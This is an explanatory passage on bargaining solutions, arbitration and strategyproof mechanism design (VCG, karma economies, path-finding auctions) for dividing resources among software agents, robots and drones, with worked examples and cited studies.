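All four rules are symmetric and efficient, except that the egalitarian rule can leave resources unused. If B could use only 3 hours, the egalitarian rule would give both agents a gain of 6 and leave one hour idle, because giving that hour to A would make their gains unequal. In practice an arbiter would let A have it. The utilitarian rule ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave an agent worse off than with no deal unless the arbiter excludes such outcomes.

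### The quarrel over independence

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their rule in 1975 because they objected to contraction independence. Suppose B could use only 5 hours instead of 6. Nash's solution would still give B 5 hours, which is now all B could want, while A would get half of what it wants. The lost options would not have been chosen, but they showed how much each agent was giving up.

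Nash's solution can also leave an agent worse off when the available options improve. Suppose the arbiter can give A and B 75 points each, or 100 to one and nothing to the other, or any lottery between these. An upgrade adds an option worth 100 to A and 70 to B. The product of their points is 7,000 under this option, compared with 5,625 for the equal split, so Nash's solution moves to the new option and B loses 5 points. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both would rise to about 77.

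Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two agents consider a bargain fair when they have many options, they should be willing to rule out some of the other options. The axiom can also help an arbiter by removing an incentive to lie. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's share depends on how many hours B could use, including hours that it will never get. If B falsely claims that it could use all ten, its share rises from 3.75 hours to 5 under this rule but doesn't change under Nash's solution.

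The example also shows why Kalai and Smorodinsky kept only the weaker form of monotonicity. If B really becomes able to use all ten hours, A's share falls from 6.25 hours to 5, although every earlier option is still available. Under the egalitarian rule, A keeps its 6.67 hours.

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) objects to both Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If two agents want one item that can't be divided, both rules prescribe a fair coin toss. But an arbiter who judges uncertain outcomes by their average value can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results. Peitler proposes relative utilitarianism, which sets each agent's utility at 0 for no deal and 1 for its best outcome, and then maximises the sum. With a single item, the sum is the same whichever agent gets it, so the arbiter may pick either.

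Many people would reply that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both agents a chance. Peitler answers that some of the toss's appeal comes from separate considerations, such as preventing favouritism or respecting people who care about the procedure. Favouritism is a real concern when a firm's own model settles the firm's disputes, so there is still a good case for a toss that everyone can check.

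In the dispute over the release, none of these three rules accounts for which team's test matters more, because each measures an agent's gain only against that agent's own alternatives. To give the run to the team that would lose more without it, the arbiter has to compare the teams' losses directly.

### A common scale

Suppose A now reports its gains in smaller units, so that an hour is worth 3 instead of 1, although its work hasn't changed. Under the utilitarian rule, A's share jumps from 4 hours to all 10, because an hour now appears to be worth more to A than to B. Under the egalitarian rule, it falls from 6.67 hours to 4, because A now needs fewer hours to match B's gain. Nash's solution still gives A 5 hours, because tripling A's gains triples the product of the two agents' gains for every split, so the same split still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives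 A 6.25 hours, because it compares the agents' gains as fractions of their own maximums.

Adding utilities or equalizing gains therefore requires a scale on which one unit means the same for both agents. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, relates adding utilities to the aim of making the total as large as possible, and equalizing gains to the aim of sharing it fairly. A firm that owns both agents can supply this scale, for example by pricing each day of delay in dollars. When the agents work for different firms, each firm can choose its own units, and an arbiter has no obvious way to convert one firm's units into the other's.

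Scale invariance does not protect Nash's solution from every misreport. An agent that values the first few hours much more than later ones gets less, because a few hours easily satisfy it. If A's gain from *x* hours were √*x*, its share would fall from 5 hours to 4, so A would do better to report that every hour is worth the same to it. In the standard theory, a utility curve of this shape also describes dislike of risk, and Kıbrıs notes that an agent can gain under Nash's solution by acting less cautious than it is.

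### Claims about the fallback

Agents can also exaggerate their disagreement points. Suppose B says that it can rent another machine if there is no deal, and that this fallback is worth 4 to it. Nash's solution now maximises *x* × (20 − 2*x* − 4), which is largest at *x* = 4. B's share rises from 5 hours to 6, the most it can use, just because it made the claim. If the claim is false, A has lost an hour because B lied about its fallback.

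The same claim also raises B's share from 3.75 hours to 4.67 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and from 3.33 to 4.67 under the egalitarian rule. The utilitarian rule is the only one under which the claim has no effect.

If both agents exaggerate the value of their fallbacks, they can prevent a deal. Suppose A claims a fallback worth 7 and B claims one worth 8. A then appears to need at least 7 of the 10 available hours and B at least 4, so the arbiter finds no acceptable division. Both agents end up with nothing, because their true fallbacks are worth nothing.

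An arbiter can verify B's fallback by asking for a price quote or a reservation. It can also announce one fallback for everybody, but that choice affects the result too. If the machine stays idle without a deal, Nash's solution gives A 5 hours. If a coin toss decides who gets the whole machine, the fallbacks are worth 5 to A and 6 to B on average, and A's share rises to 6 hours. The coin toss favours A because A could use all ten hours if it won. A verified fallback can still be a problem if one agent can threaten to make the other's worse.

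### Bargaining without an arbiter

In Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982, two agents take turns to propose a division until one accepts, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. Suppose each round leaves a fraction δ of the value. The responder will accept any offer at least as good as δ times what it could get by proposing in the next round. When the agents are dividing a single sum of 1 and the proposer always gets *x*, this means

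1 − *x* = δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

The first proposer offers this division, and the other agent accepts at once. In the machine example, if each round of delay reduces the value by 10%, A gets 5.26 hours when it proposes first and 4.74 when B does. As rounds get shorter and the loss per round shrinks, both figures approach 5, Nash's solution. Kıbrıs credits Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky with showing in 1986 that this convergence holds in general. An arbiter who uses Nash's solution therefore awards the division that patient, well-informed agents would have agreed on by themselves.

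Another argument for Nash's solution applies when agents cannot agree on which rule to use. Kıbrıs describes a procedure by Eric van Damme in which each agent names a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, the arbiter removes every option that gives an agent more than its own rule awarded it, applies both rules to the remaining options, and repeats. Suppose A names Kalai–Smorodinsky, which gives it 6.25 hours, and B names Nash. A's share under its own rule falls to 5.56 hours after the first cut, then to 5.26, then to 5.13, approaching 5. This happens because Kalai–Smorodinsky bases A's share on the most A could get, and every cut reduces that maximum. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both agents to name Nash's.

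Both results assume that the agents know each other's utilities. If they don't, an agent may reject a reasonable offer in the hope of a better one, and the delay uses up part of what they are dividing.

### Choosing between final offers

Final-offer arbitration is meant to undo the chilling effect by preventing the arbiter from compromising. Each side submits one offer, and the arbiter must choose one of the two, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. The economist Carl Stevens suggested the method in 1966, and Major League Baseball has used it for salary disputes since 1975.

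If both sides know exactly what the arbiter considers fair, they will both offer it, since anything greedier loses. The more interesting case is when they can only guess. Suppose A and B expect the arbiter's ideal share for A to be around 5 hours, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A asks for 5 + *a* hours and B offers A 5 − *a*, so each wins half the time. If A asks for a little more, it gains that amount in the half of cases that it wins. But the point halfway between the offers also moves, by half as much, and A loses 2*a* hours whenever the arbiter's ideal falls in the gap. The gain and the loss balance when

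*a* = σ√(2π)/2, or about 1.25σ.

If σ is half an hour, A asks for 5.63 hours and B offers 4.37. The offers are moderate but don't meet. Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, found that for most common distributions the two offers stay at least two standard deviations apart, and concluded that the method may not achieve its purpose of bringing the two sides together. An arbiter can narrow the gap by being predictable, for example by publishing its formula and past decisions.

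Uncertainty about the arbiter's preferences also has a benefit. Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* showed that it widens the range of settlements both sides would accept in advance, although it moves their final offers further apart. The more risk-averse side concedes more in its offer and so wins more often. An agent that is indifferent to risk would therefore have an advantage over one whose principal has more to fear from losing.

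When a dispute covers two issues, the arbiter can choose an offer for each issue or one side's whole package. Stevens warned that packages might leave the arbiter with two unworkable extremes, whereas Powers argues that they make offers less extreme. If the two issues are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, then by his formula each package offer is 1.09 standard deviations from the centre on each issue, compared with 1.25 when the arbiter decides the issues separately. The party whose package is rejected also loses on both issues, which gives the parties a stronger reason to settle first.

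Yildiz's *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration* analyses a version of final-offer arbitration in which the sides make their offers in turn and each may accept the other's. Otherwise, the arbiter picks the offer with the larger Nash product. The outcome is the same as in Rubinstein's model of unlimited bargaining, even though the process lasts only three rounds. If A opens with too greedy an offer, B can reply with a slightly more equal one that the arbiter would prefer, so A has to accept it. This could suit software agents, because they would get the same outcome with a firm deadline. In equilibrium the arbiter never has to decide. Baseball comes fairly close to this, as 80% of the cases that go to an arbitrator settle before the decision.

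### More than two agents

The formulas extend easily to a swarm, though the result is harder to interpret. For Nash's solution, the arbiter chooses the division that maximizes the product of all the agents' gains. A computer can find this division for hundreds of agents when the options are as simple as hours on a machine.

If 200 agents share 10 hours, each gains in proportion to its time and none has a fallback, Nash's solution gives every agent three minutes. That is useless if a test takes half an hour. The arbiter can instead hold a lottery for twenty half-hour slots, giving each agent a 10% chance of winning one.

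Treating agents equally may also mean treating their principals unequally, because a team that starts ten copies of its agent would get ten shares. The arbiter can prevent this with a weighted form of Nash's solution, which raises each agent's gain to a power, the agent's weight, before multiplying the gains together. If the weights of a team's agents always add up to the same total, extra copies bring the team no extra time.

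The egalitarian rule greatly reduces the total gain when one agent benefits very little. Suppose ten agents share 10 hours, and nine of them gain 1 per hour while the tenth gains 0.1. To equalize their gains, the arbiter must give the tenth agent 5.26 hours, more than the other nine get together. Under the utilitarian rule, by contrast, the tenth agent might never get any time.

With three or more agents, some of them can make a deal without the rest. Suppose three agents together can produce 10, and any two that leave can produce 8. An equal split gives each agent 3.33, so any pair has 6.67 and would do better to leave. No other split of 10 works, because satisfying all three pairs would take at least 12. A disagreement point covers only the case where nobody cooperates, so none of the four rules accounts for these partial deals. An arbiter can hold such a group together only if it can stop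 agents from leaving, or if someone outside the group gives them enough extra to stay.

### When nobody knows the utilities

All these rules require each agent to put a number on every outcome. An agent built on a language model can easily say which of two plans it prefers, but if it rates them 7.3 and 5.1, those numbers may mean very little.

In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) consider an arbiter that knows only the direction in which each agent would like to move from the current proposal. The arbiter can estimate these directions by suggesting small changes and asking each agent whether it prefers them. Gupta and colleagues proved that no method using only these directions can always find the Nash solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

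In their example, two agents must choose a point between 0 and 1, where A wants 0 and B wants 1. If each agent's cost is the square of its distance from its favourite point, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give 0.5. If A's cost is instead the fourth power of the distance, Nash's solution moves to about 0.60 and Kalai–Smorodinsky's to about 0.62. In both cases A prefers points closer to 0 and B prefers points closer to 1, so an arbiter that sees only the direction of each agent's preference can't tell the cases apart.

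Kıbrıs explains an older theorem by Lloyd Shapley, which shows that if a rule for two agents uses only their rankings of a continuous range of outcomes, it must either let one agent dictate or always choose disagreement. The result doesn't hold for three agents, for whom a reasonable rule based on rankings exists.

Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by using directions and distances instead of utilities. Their method starts from any proposal and repeatedly moves it a small step. Each agent pulls the proposal in its preferred direction, with a force proportional to the proposal's distance from that agent's favourite outcome. In the example, the pulls balance at 0.5 whichever cost A has. The method is symmetric, and they proved that it converges if the agents' hidden costs are smooth and curve upwards strongly enough. It then settles where no small change would help every agent.

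This method works only when proposals can change gradually, so it could help choose a meeting point for robots or a mix of computing resources, but not the winner of a single test run. An agent can also gain by exaggerating its preference. If A's favourite point is 0 and B's is 0.8, the pulls balance at 0.4. If B says that its favourite is 1, they balance at 0.5, which is closer to what B really wants.

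Another approach is to train a model to predict the fair outcome. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) describes a neural network that proposes utilities for each agent from a description of the agents, including their disagreement points, without being told the full range of possible deals. A correction late in the calculation pushes the proposal towards a larger Nash product. Every proposal left all agents at least as well off as with no deal. On artificial problems, the network reached 99.45% of the efficiency of Nash's solution. On two collections of human negotiations, it reached 88.67% and 54.24%, which was 20 to 60 percentage points better than similar models without the correction. The 54.24% result is a reason not to let such a model make binding decisions yet, especially where there are few enough options for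 an arbiter to calculate the Nash product directly.

Neither method gives agents a reason to be truthful, but Peitler designed a game that does so without payments. Each agent proposes an outcome and states how good it is for every agent, on a scale from 0 for no deal to 1 for that agent's best outcome. If the proposals differ, the agents consider the one with the highest total in turn. Each can accept the outcome or take a prize worth exactly the number stated for that agent. An agent whose number is too high will take the prize, leaving all the others with only their disagreement utilities. A proposer who inflates another agent's benefits therefore risks losing the whole deal. In equilibrium, all agents propose the same outcome, which maximises the relative utilitarian sum. But the agents need to know one another's utilities well enough to state them accurately, so the game is more useful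 when the arbiter lacks this information than when the agents do.

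## Mechanisms that make honest reports pay

An arbiter that divides machine time usually knows only what the agents tell it, and most of the bargaining rules reward an agent that exaggerates. Peitler's game avoids this only when the agents know one another's utilities. If the arbiter can charge the agents, they don't need to know this, because it can set the charges so that each agent does best by telling the truth.

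In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an outcome and, often, payments. It is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

### Charging agents for the losses they cause

The best-known strategyproof mechanism is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which combines work that three economists published between 1961 and 1973. Agents report how much each possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the greatest reported total. It then charges each agent for the loss that the agent causes the others:

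payment = (the most the others could have had in total without the agent) − (what the others get in total from the chosen outcome).

Suppose tonight's only test run is worth $100 to the payments team and $60 to the search team. The payments agent gets the run and pays $60, the value the search team loses by not getting it. To win, the search agent would have to claim more than $100, and it would then pay $100 for a run worth $60.

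The proof that honesty is best takes only a few lines. Let *v*(*a*) be an agent's true value for outcome *a*, and let *R*(*a*) be the total value that the others report for it. If the mechanism chooses *a*, the agent ends up with

*v*(*a*) + *R*(*a*) − (the most the others could have had without it).

The agent's report cannot change the last term, so the agent does best under the outcome that maximises *v*(*a*) + *R*(*a*). The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises the agent's reported value plus *R*(*a*). If the agent reports honestly, the two sums are the same, so the mechanism chooses the agent's best outcome. A false report cannot improve on that, whether or not the other agents are honest.

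Suppose three agents queue for one machine, and each needs it for one slot. Waiting costs A 9 per slot, B 6 and C 2. The cheapest order is A, B, C, in which B waits one slot and C waits two, at a total cost of 10. Without A, B would go first and C would wait one slot, at a total cost of 2, so A pays the difference, 8. Without B, C would wait one slot less, so B pays 2. C pays nothing because it delays nobody.

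The table shows what happens if A pretends to be in less of a hurry, or B in more of one.

| Report | Order | Cost of waiting | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A honestly reports 9 | A, B, C | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| A claims 5 | B, A, C | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| B honestly reports 6 | A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B claims 10 | B, A, C | 0 | 11 | 11 |

If A claims 5, it avoids most of its payment but loses more from the extra wait than it saves. If B claims 10, it moves to the front but must pay for delaying both A and C. A lie that leaves the order unchanged makes no difference to the liar. A would pay 8 whether it claimed 7 or 700, because its payment depends only on what the others report.

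VCG is not budget-balanced, meaning its payments do not sum to zero. Here the arbiter collects 10. Returning the money to the agents can give them a new reason to lie, and no mechanism avoids this conflict in general. The proof also assumes that each agent reports under only one name.

### When the best outcome is too hard to find

The proof requires the mechanism to find the best outcome exactly. This is easy for the queue, where sorting the agents by waiting cost is enough. For many other problems nobody knows a fast exact method, so engineers use approximations, which usually means the mechanism is no longer strategyproof.

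Suppose A's test takes three slots and waiting costs A 5 per slot, while B's test takes one slot and waiting costs B 4 per slot. B should go first, because A then loses 5 by waiting, whereas B would lose 12 if A went first. A scheduler that ranks agents only by waiting cost per slot puts A first, and VCG charges A the 12 that B loses. If A falsely claims a waiting cost of 3 per slot, the scheduler puts B first. A then loses 5 by waiting and pays nothing, so the lie saves it 7.

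Nisan and Ronen (2011) proved in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that essentially every reasonable approximation for auctions of bundles of goods, and for a wide class of cost-minimisation problems, becomes open to manipulation when a designer combines it with VCG payments. They suggest letting agents improve the algorithm's answer. In the example, A could propose that B go first instead of lying to get that result.

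A more common remedy is to make the mechanism maximal in range. The designer fixes a set of outcomes, called the range, before seeing any reports, and the mechanism always chooses the best outcome in that set. The earlier proof still works because the agent cannot change the set and the mechanism makes the best choice within it. The crude scheduler is not maximal in range, because it can produce either order, depending on the reports, but does not always pick the better one.

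*Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) described this as the only known general-purpose technique for agents whose preferences take more than one number to express, and noted that most approximation algorithms do not satisfy the condition. A designer also has to choose the size of the range. *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) explained that a larger range can contain better outcomes but takes more computation to search.

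### Paths for hundreds of agents

Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, applied this idea to robots and drones that belong to different owners. The agents move on a graph, one step at a time. Two agents have a vertex conflict if they would occupy the same place at the same time, and an edge conflict if they would swap places along an edge. A valid plan gives the agents paths with neither kind of conflict.

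Each agent reports what arriving is worth to it and what each step of travelling or waiting costs. Its welfare is the value of arriving minus the cost of the journey. An agent might exaggerate its cost of delay so that others have to go round it. Friedrich and colleagues assume that agents do not lie about their starting points or destinations, since a path between the wrong places would be useless to them.

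If an agent's path would cost more than arriving is worth to it, the agent does not move and pays nothing. This helps make the mechanisms individually rational, meaning that no agent ends up worse off by taking part.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow very quickly with the number of agents. The three mechanisms differ in how much of the problem they address.

**Payment-CBS** searches all possible plans, starting with each agent's shortest path and resolving conflicts until it finds the best valid plan. To calculate payments, it solves the problem again with each agent removed in turn, so 200 agents require 201 searches.

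**Exhaustive-PBS** considers only plans in which some agents have priority over others. Whenever two paths collide, it creates two branches, one for each agent giving way. It follows every branch to the end and picks the best resulting plan. The branches depend on the agents' starting points and goals but not on their reported costs, so no agent can change the set of plans considered by lying about its costs.

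**Monte-Carlo prioritized planning (MCPP)** draws a fixed number of priority orders at random before it reads the reports. For each order, it plans one agent's path at a time, avoiding the paths of agents with higher priority. It then picks the order with the greatest total welfare. With 200 agents and 100 orders, this takes 20,000 single-agent path searches, far fewer than trying every possible order would take.

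Friedrich and colleagues compared these mechanisms with a first-come-first-served rule, which plans for the agents in one random order and charges them nothing. European Union regulations for drone airspace use a rule of this kind. The first-come-first-served rule is strategyproof only because it ignores what the agents report about their costs. Each test covered 100 random problems, with a time limit of 60 or 90 minutes depending on the map.

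| Mechanism | How the work grows with the number of agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-CBS | Exponentially, in the worst case | Highest welfare, but ran out of time on larger problems |
| Exhaustive-PBS | Exponentially, in the worst case | Close to Payment-CBS in both welfare and speed |
| MCPP, 100 orders | Roughly in proportion, and faster on crowded maps | Better welfare than the baseline, with runs of 1,800 agents and more |
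| First come, first served | Roughly in proportion | Fastest, with the lowest welfare |

For a swarm of several hundred agents, MCPP is therefore the practical choice. Its 100 orders are independent, so computers can plan them in parallel. Drawing many more orders would help only a little. If the welfare of random orders follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above.

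MCPP adds more welfare when the agents differ more. If a minute's delay costs every drone about the same, it hardly matters which one goes first. Friedrich and colleagues could make the gain over first come, first served as large as they liked by changing the simulated costs and values. On a three-dimensional map of Paris, even the best possible plan was only slightly better than a random order, because the drones had enough room to avoid one another.

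In a test with 1,810 agents on a 32-by-32 grid, most payments were zero or very small. Friedrich and colleagues take this to mean that agents caused one another little harm, but the payment rule also keeps payments low. To save computing, MCPP leaves an agent's path in all 100 plans and checks whether the others would have preferred a different plan, rather than replanning as if the agent were absent. An agent pays only if its report changes which plan wins, so it can hold up dozens of others and pay nothing. Honesty is still its best strategy, but the payments would be a poor guide to which agents cause congestion.

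Running a separate auction at every crossing avoids large calculations, but Friedrich and colleagues warn that it can lose the guarantee of truthful bidding. They cite an earlier mechanism that auctions each move and is truthful only for agents that look no further than their next step. An agent that plans its whole route may bid falsely at one crossing to gain an advantage at a later one.

### Adding fairness

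A mechanism that maximises total welfare can give one agent a direct path and make another wait a long time. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, criticise Friedrich and colleagues' mechanisms for this and add three requirements. The welfare of any two agents may differ by no more than a set amount. The plan must make the worst-off agent as well off as possible. It must also be proportionally fair, meaning that switching to any other plan would change the agents' welfare by percentages that add up to zero or less.

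The last requirement is closely related to Nash's solution, and it can be impossible to meet when there are only a few options. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and whichever goes first gets a welfare of 2 while the other gets 1. Swapping them would change one robot's welfare by +100% and the other's by −50%. These changes add up to +50%, so the current order is not proportionally fair, and the reverse order fails for the same reason. A planner that required proportional fairness could choose neither order, so it would need a lottery or a rule for taking turns.

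Anand and colleagues' faster algorithm took at most about 3 seconds on four maps, while the slower one took up to 92 seconds. Both solved a smaller share of problems as the number of agents grew.

They also state that their mechanism is truthful, but this is doubtful. It chooses the best plan from a list of fair ones, and it compiles that list using the agents' reported costs. An agent that is doing much better than the others could overstate its costs so that its favourite plan looks fair enough to stay on the list. The usual proof of truthfulness does not apply, because it requires a list that does not depend on the agents' reports.

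*Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of path-finding methods, describes a simpler design. The planner fixes one priority order without using the agents' reports, plans the paths, and charges a tax similar to VCG's. If the planner also ignores the reported costs, agents have no reason to lie, but their reports do not affect the plan. If it uses those costs, fixing the order does not by itself guarantee honesty.

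### What can an agent pay with?

All these proofs assume that agents dislike paying. But a warehouse robot owns nothing, and a coding agent's local objective may not include money. If the agents in the queue cared only about waiting, all three would claim the highest number they could.

A principal can make payments matter to an agent by including them in its objective. For example, it might give a coding agent a computing budget and count unspent money toward the agent's success. Otherwise, the agent would lose nothing by spending it all on its first dispute.

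When agents work for different principals, the principals can pay real money, but this gives the richer ones an advantage. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to surge pricing for taxis, which is meant to give rides to the people who need them most but in practice gives them to those who can afford them.

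Agents can also trade something else that their principals value. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) has aircraft pay one another in carbon emission credits. Aircraft approaching the same point must agree on an order of arrival. They take turns choosing their favourite order, and each choice adds to what the choosing aircraft will pay the others if that order wins. An aircraft that dislikes an order may come to accept it as the promised compensation grows. When the choices begin to repeat, the payments change in smaller steps, until every aircraft is nearly indifferent between the remaining orders.

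In 1,000 simulations with four aircraft and 24 possible orders, the total cost was the lowest possible in at least three-quarters of runs and at worst 20.3% above that minimum. The aircraft pay one another, so the payments sum to zero. Im and colleagues proved that the procedure always ends, but their upper limit for this case is more than 10¹⁸⁰ steps, so the simulations are better evidence that it ends in a reasonable time. The procedure is not strategyproof. The model assumes that each aircraft makes the best choice for its current turn rather than planning several turns ahead.

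### Karma

Agents that meet repeatedly can give up future priority in exchange for priority now. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani et al., 2019) proposes such a system for self-driving cars at crossings. Each car has points called karma. When two cars meet, each secretly bids some of its karma, and the higher bidder goes first and gives karma to the other. A car that gives way now can therefore outbid others later, even if it never meets the same car again.

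Suppose coding agents A and B each have 10 points and want the same test machine. A is in no hurry and bids 1, while B has a deadline and bids 4. B gets the machine and pays A 4 points, so A has 14 points the next time it needs something urgently. A coin toss settles ties. In another version, the winner pays into a common pool, which the system shares among all the agents.

Karma is not strategyproof in the way VCG is. An agent's bid depends on how many points it has and what it expects to need later, as well as on how urgent the current job is. Karma still discourages exaggeration, because an agent can claim that any job is urgent but soon runs out of points if it claims this about every job.

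Elokda and colleagues proved that such a system has a stationary equilibrium, in which the distribution of karma across the population stays constant. The proof assumes a population so large that no single agent affects this distribution. It does not show that the equilibrium is unique or that agents would learn to reach it.

They then calculated equilibria and simulated 200 agents, each taking part in 1,000 contests. The penalty for losing a contest was usually 1 but occasionally 10, and agents often had some warning that an urgent need was coming. In equilibrium, agents bid more when their need was urgent. Agents that were short of karma bid nothing if they expected an urgent need soon, so that they could save up.

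When agents valued the future almost as much as the present, karma's results were close to those of an all-knowing allocator that always served the more urgent agent. Karma also shared the resource much more evenly, without requiring information about anyone's urgency. These agents followed strategies calculated for them, so it is less certain how well agents would do if they had to work out their own bids.

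Censi and colleagues had found a similar result in simulations of 200 cars. For cars that gave enough weight to the future, equilibrium bidding was more efficient than bidding 1 point whenever a car was in a hurry. A car with plenty of karma can bid more than 1, which helps it win when it is in a hurry.

In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2026), warehouse robots used karma to decide which of two robots had to replan its path. This reduced the differences in service times without making the warehouse less efficient. The result supports karma as a way to share out delays, but because the robots were cooperative, it does not test whether karma restrains selfish agents.

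### Credits for airspace

*Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility* (Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) presents a credit system for drones that need to cross several crowded areas on one flight. The airspace operator divides the airspace into sectors and limits how many drones can use each one at a time. Drones receive "air-credits" and can save unspent credits for later auctions.

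The operator announces a price for each sector at each time, and each drone replies with the route it wants at those prices. Prices rise where too many drones want to fly and fall where there is room. This can leave a drone with only a fraction of a route, so the operator then ranks the drones by how much of their favourite route they received, and each in turn chooses the best remaining route it can afford. The operator learns which routes the drones want but not how much a flight is worth to them.

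Maheshwari and colleagues tested the system on 177 simulated deliveries over Toulouse, France, with 13 auctions held over about 100 minutes. They compared it with two simpler auctions that raised the price of overcrowded sectors until demand fit capacity. In one, drones had to stay within a budget of credits. In the other, drones weighed the value of a flight against its price. The table shows how many drones never got a route when the airspace had 50% or 60% of the capacity needed to serve every request.

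| Method | Unserved at 60% capacity | Unserved at 50% capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Value minus price, no budget | 24 | 70 |
| Simple auction with credits | 0 | 43 |
| Maheshwari and colleagues' system | 0 | 35 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the drones budgets, since even the simple auction with credits left far fewer drones on the ground. At 50% capacity, the new system delayed slightly more drones than the simple credit auction (27 compared with 22) but served eight more.

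The test assumed that every drone followed the bidding procedure honestly. The system protects private information, but nobody has proved that it makes honesty the best strategy, and Maheshwari and colleagues say it still needs a way to audit the drones. The operator also assigned credits at random, whereas in a real city someone would have to decide whether an air ambulance should get more credits than a drone delivering pizza.

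### When karma fails

Karma is valuable only to an agent that expects to use it later, so an agent that ignores the future bids everything it has. In Elokda and colleagues' simulations, when all agents did this and winners paid losers directly, all the karma ended up with one agent at a time. The rest had nothing to bid, so a coin toss decided almost every contest. Sharing the payments among all agents preserved some turn-taking but was still inefficient.

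This is a serious problem for coding agents that exist for a single task. A principal can solve it by keeping the karma in a team account, so that an agent that gives way today helps its team's next agent. A shared account also stops a team from collecting more karma by starting extra copies of its agent. But the agent must value the team's karma, which brings back the problem of what its objective includes.

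Karma also works less well when agents are too patient. When agents valued the distant future as much as the present, they hoarded karma, bidding 1 point when their need was urgent and nothing otherwise. Many agents with urgent needs had no karma, and access to the resource became much less equal. In a mixed population, patient agents built up larger reserves than impatient ones and won more often. Elokda and colleagues removed most of this advantage by taxing an agent with *k* points 0.005*k*² points and sharing the proceeds equally. An agent with 10 points is taxed 0.5, and one with 40 is taxed 8.

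Karma is least suitable when some agents really do need the resource more often than others. Elokda and colleagues took a population of agents that had urgent needs 10% of the time and added agents that had them 20% or 50% of the time. The table shows how often the added agents won.

| Needier agents in the population | Time they were urgent | Won with karma | Won with the all-knowing allocator |
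|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.2% | 60.0% |

With karma, the needier agents won fewer than half of their contests. Every agent receives the same share of the common pool, so an agent with many urgent jobs has less karma to spend on each.

Karma compares an agent's needs only with that agent's own needs at other times. If every delay became ten times as harmful to one agent, its best bids would not change, because karma can only be used to win other contests. Nash's solution has the same property, and *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) reports a proof that links karma to a goal based on Nash's product. The paper defends the result with an example: if a road system always favours commuters in a hurry, those who leave home on time gain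 nothing, and everyone has a reason to claim to be late.

That defence works when agents are urgent because they planned badly, but not for a drone that carries blood to hospitals and is urgent on every flight. The operator can give that drone a larger share of karma, but must then check what the drone is carrying, because every other drone would benefit from claiming urgent cargo too.

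## What arbitration cannot guarantee

All the methods of settling disputes described so far have drawbacks. Better design can remove some, but economists have proved that others are unavoidable under certain premises. A designer who can drop one of those premises may avoid the corresponding drawback.

### Choosing without payments

Suppose five agents vote on which of three libraries, P, Q or R, a project should use. The library with the most votes wins, and ties go to the first alphabetically. Two agents prefer P, two prefer Q, and the fifth ranks R first, Q second and P last. If everyone votes honestly, P and Q tie and P wins. If the fifth agent votes for Q instead, Q wins, and that agent gets its second choice rather than its last.

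A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, under the four premises below, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which the same agent's favourite always wins. A dictatorship is strategyproof because it ignores every report except the dictator's. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes what becomes possible without some of these premises.

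- **Three or more outcomes can win.** With only two, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option it likes less can never help an agent. But somebody has to choose the two, and that choice may matter more than the vote.
- **The rule leaves nothing to chance.** An arbiter can pick an agent at random and adopt its favourite, or pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Both rules are strategyproof, but they can produce poor results. If every agent has a different favourite and all of them rank Q second, a randomly chosen agent will never pick Q.
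- **Agents may rank the outcomes in any order.** If the outcomes lie along a line and each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite, the arbiter can choose the median.
- **Nobody pays.** With payments, VCG is strategyproof.

The arbiter could settle the dispute over the number of servers by taking the median of the proposals. The cost agent wants 8, the speed agent wants 16, and the principal can add a default of 12, which is then the median. If the speed agent demands 24, the median is still 12, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating, whereas it would gain if the arbiter split the difference. The rule would lose this property if, say, a bulk discount made 16 servers cheaper than 12, because the cost agent might then prefer 16 to 12.

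The theorem shows that some agent could gain by lying in some situation, but not that such situations are common. In a vote among 200 agents, one vote rarely decides the result, and an agent trying to exploit the rule has to guess how the others will vote.

### Selling a slot when values are private

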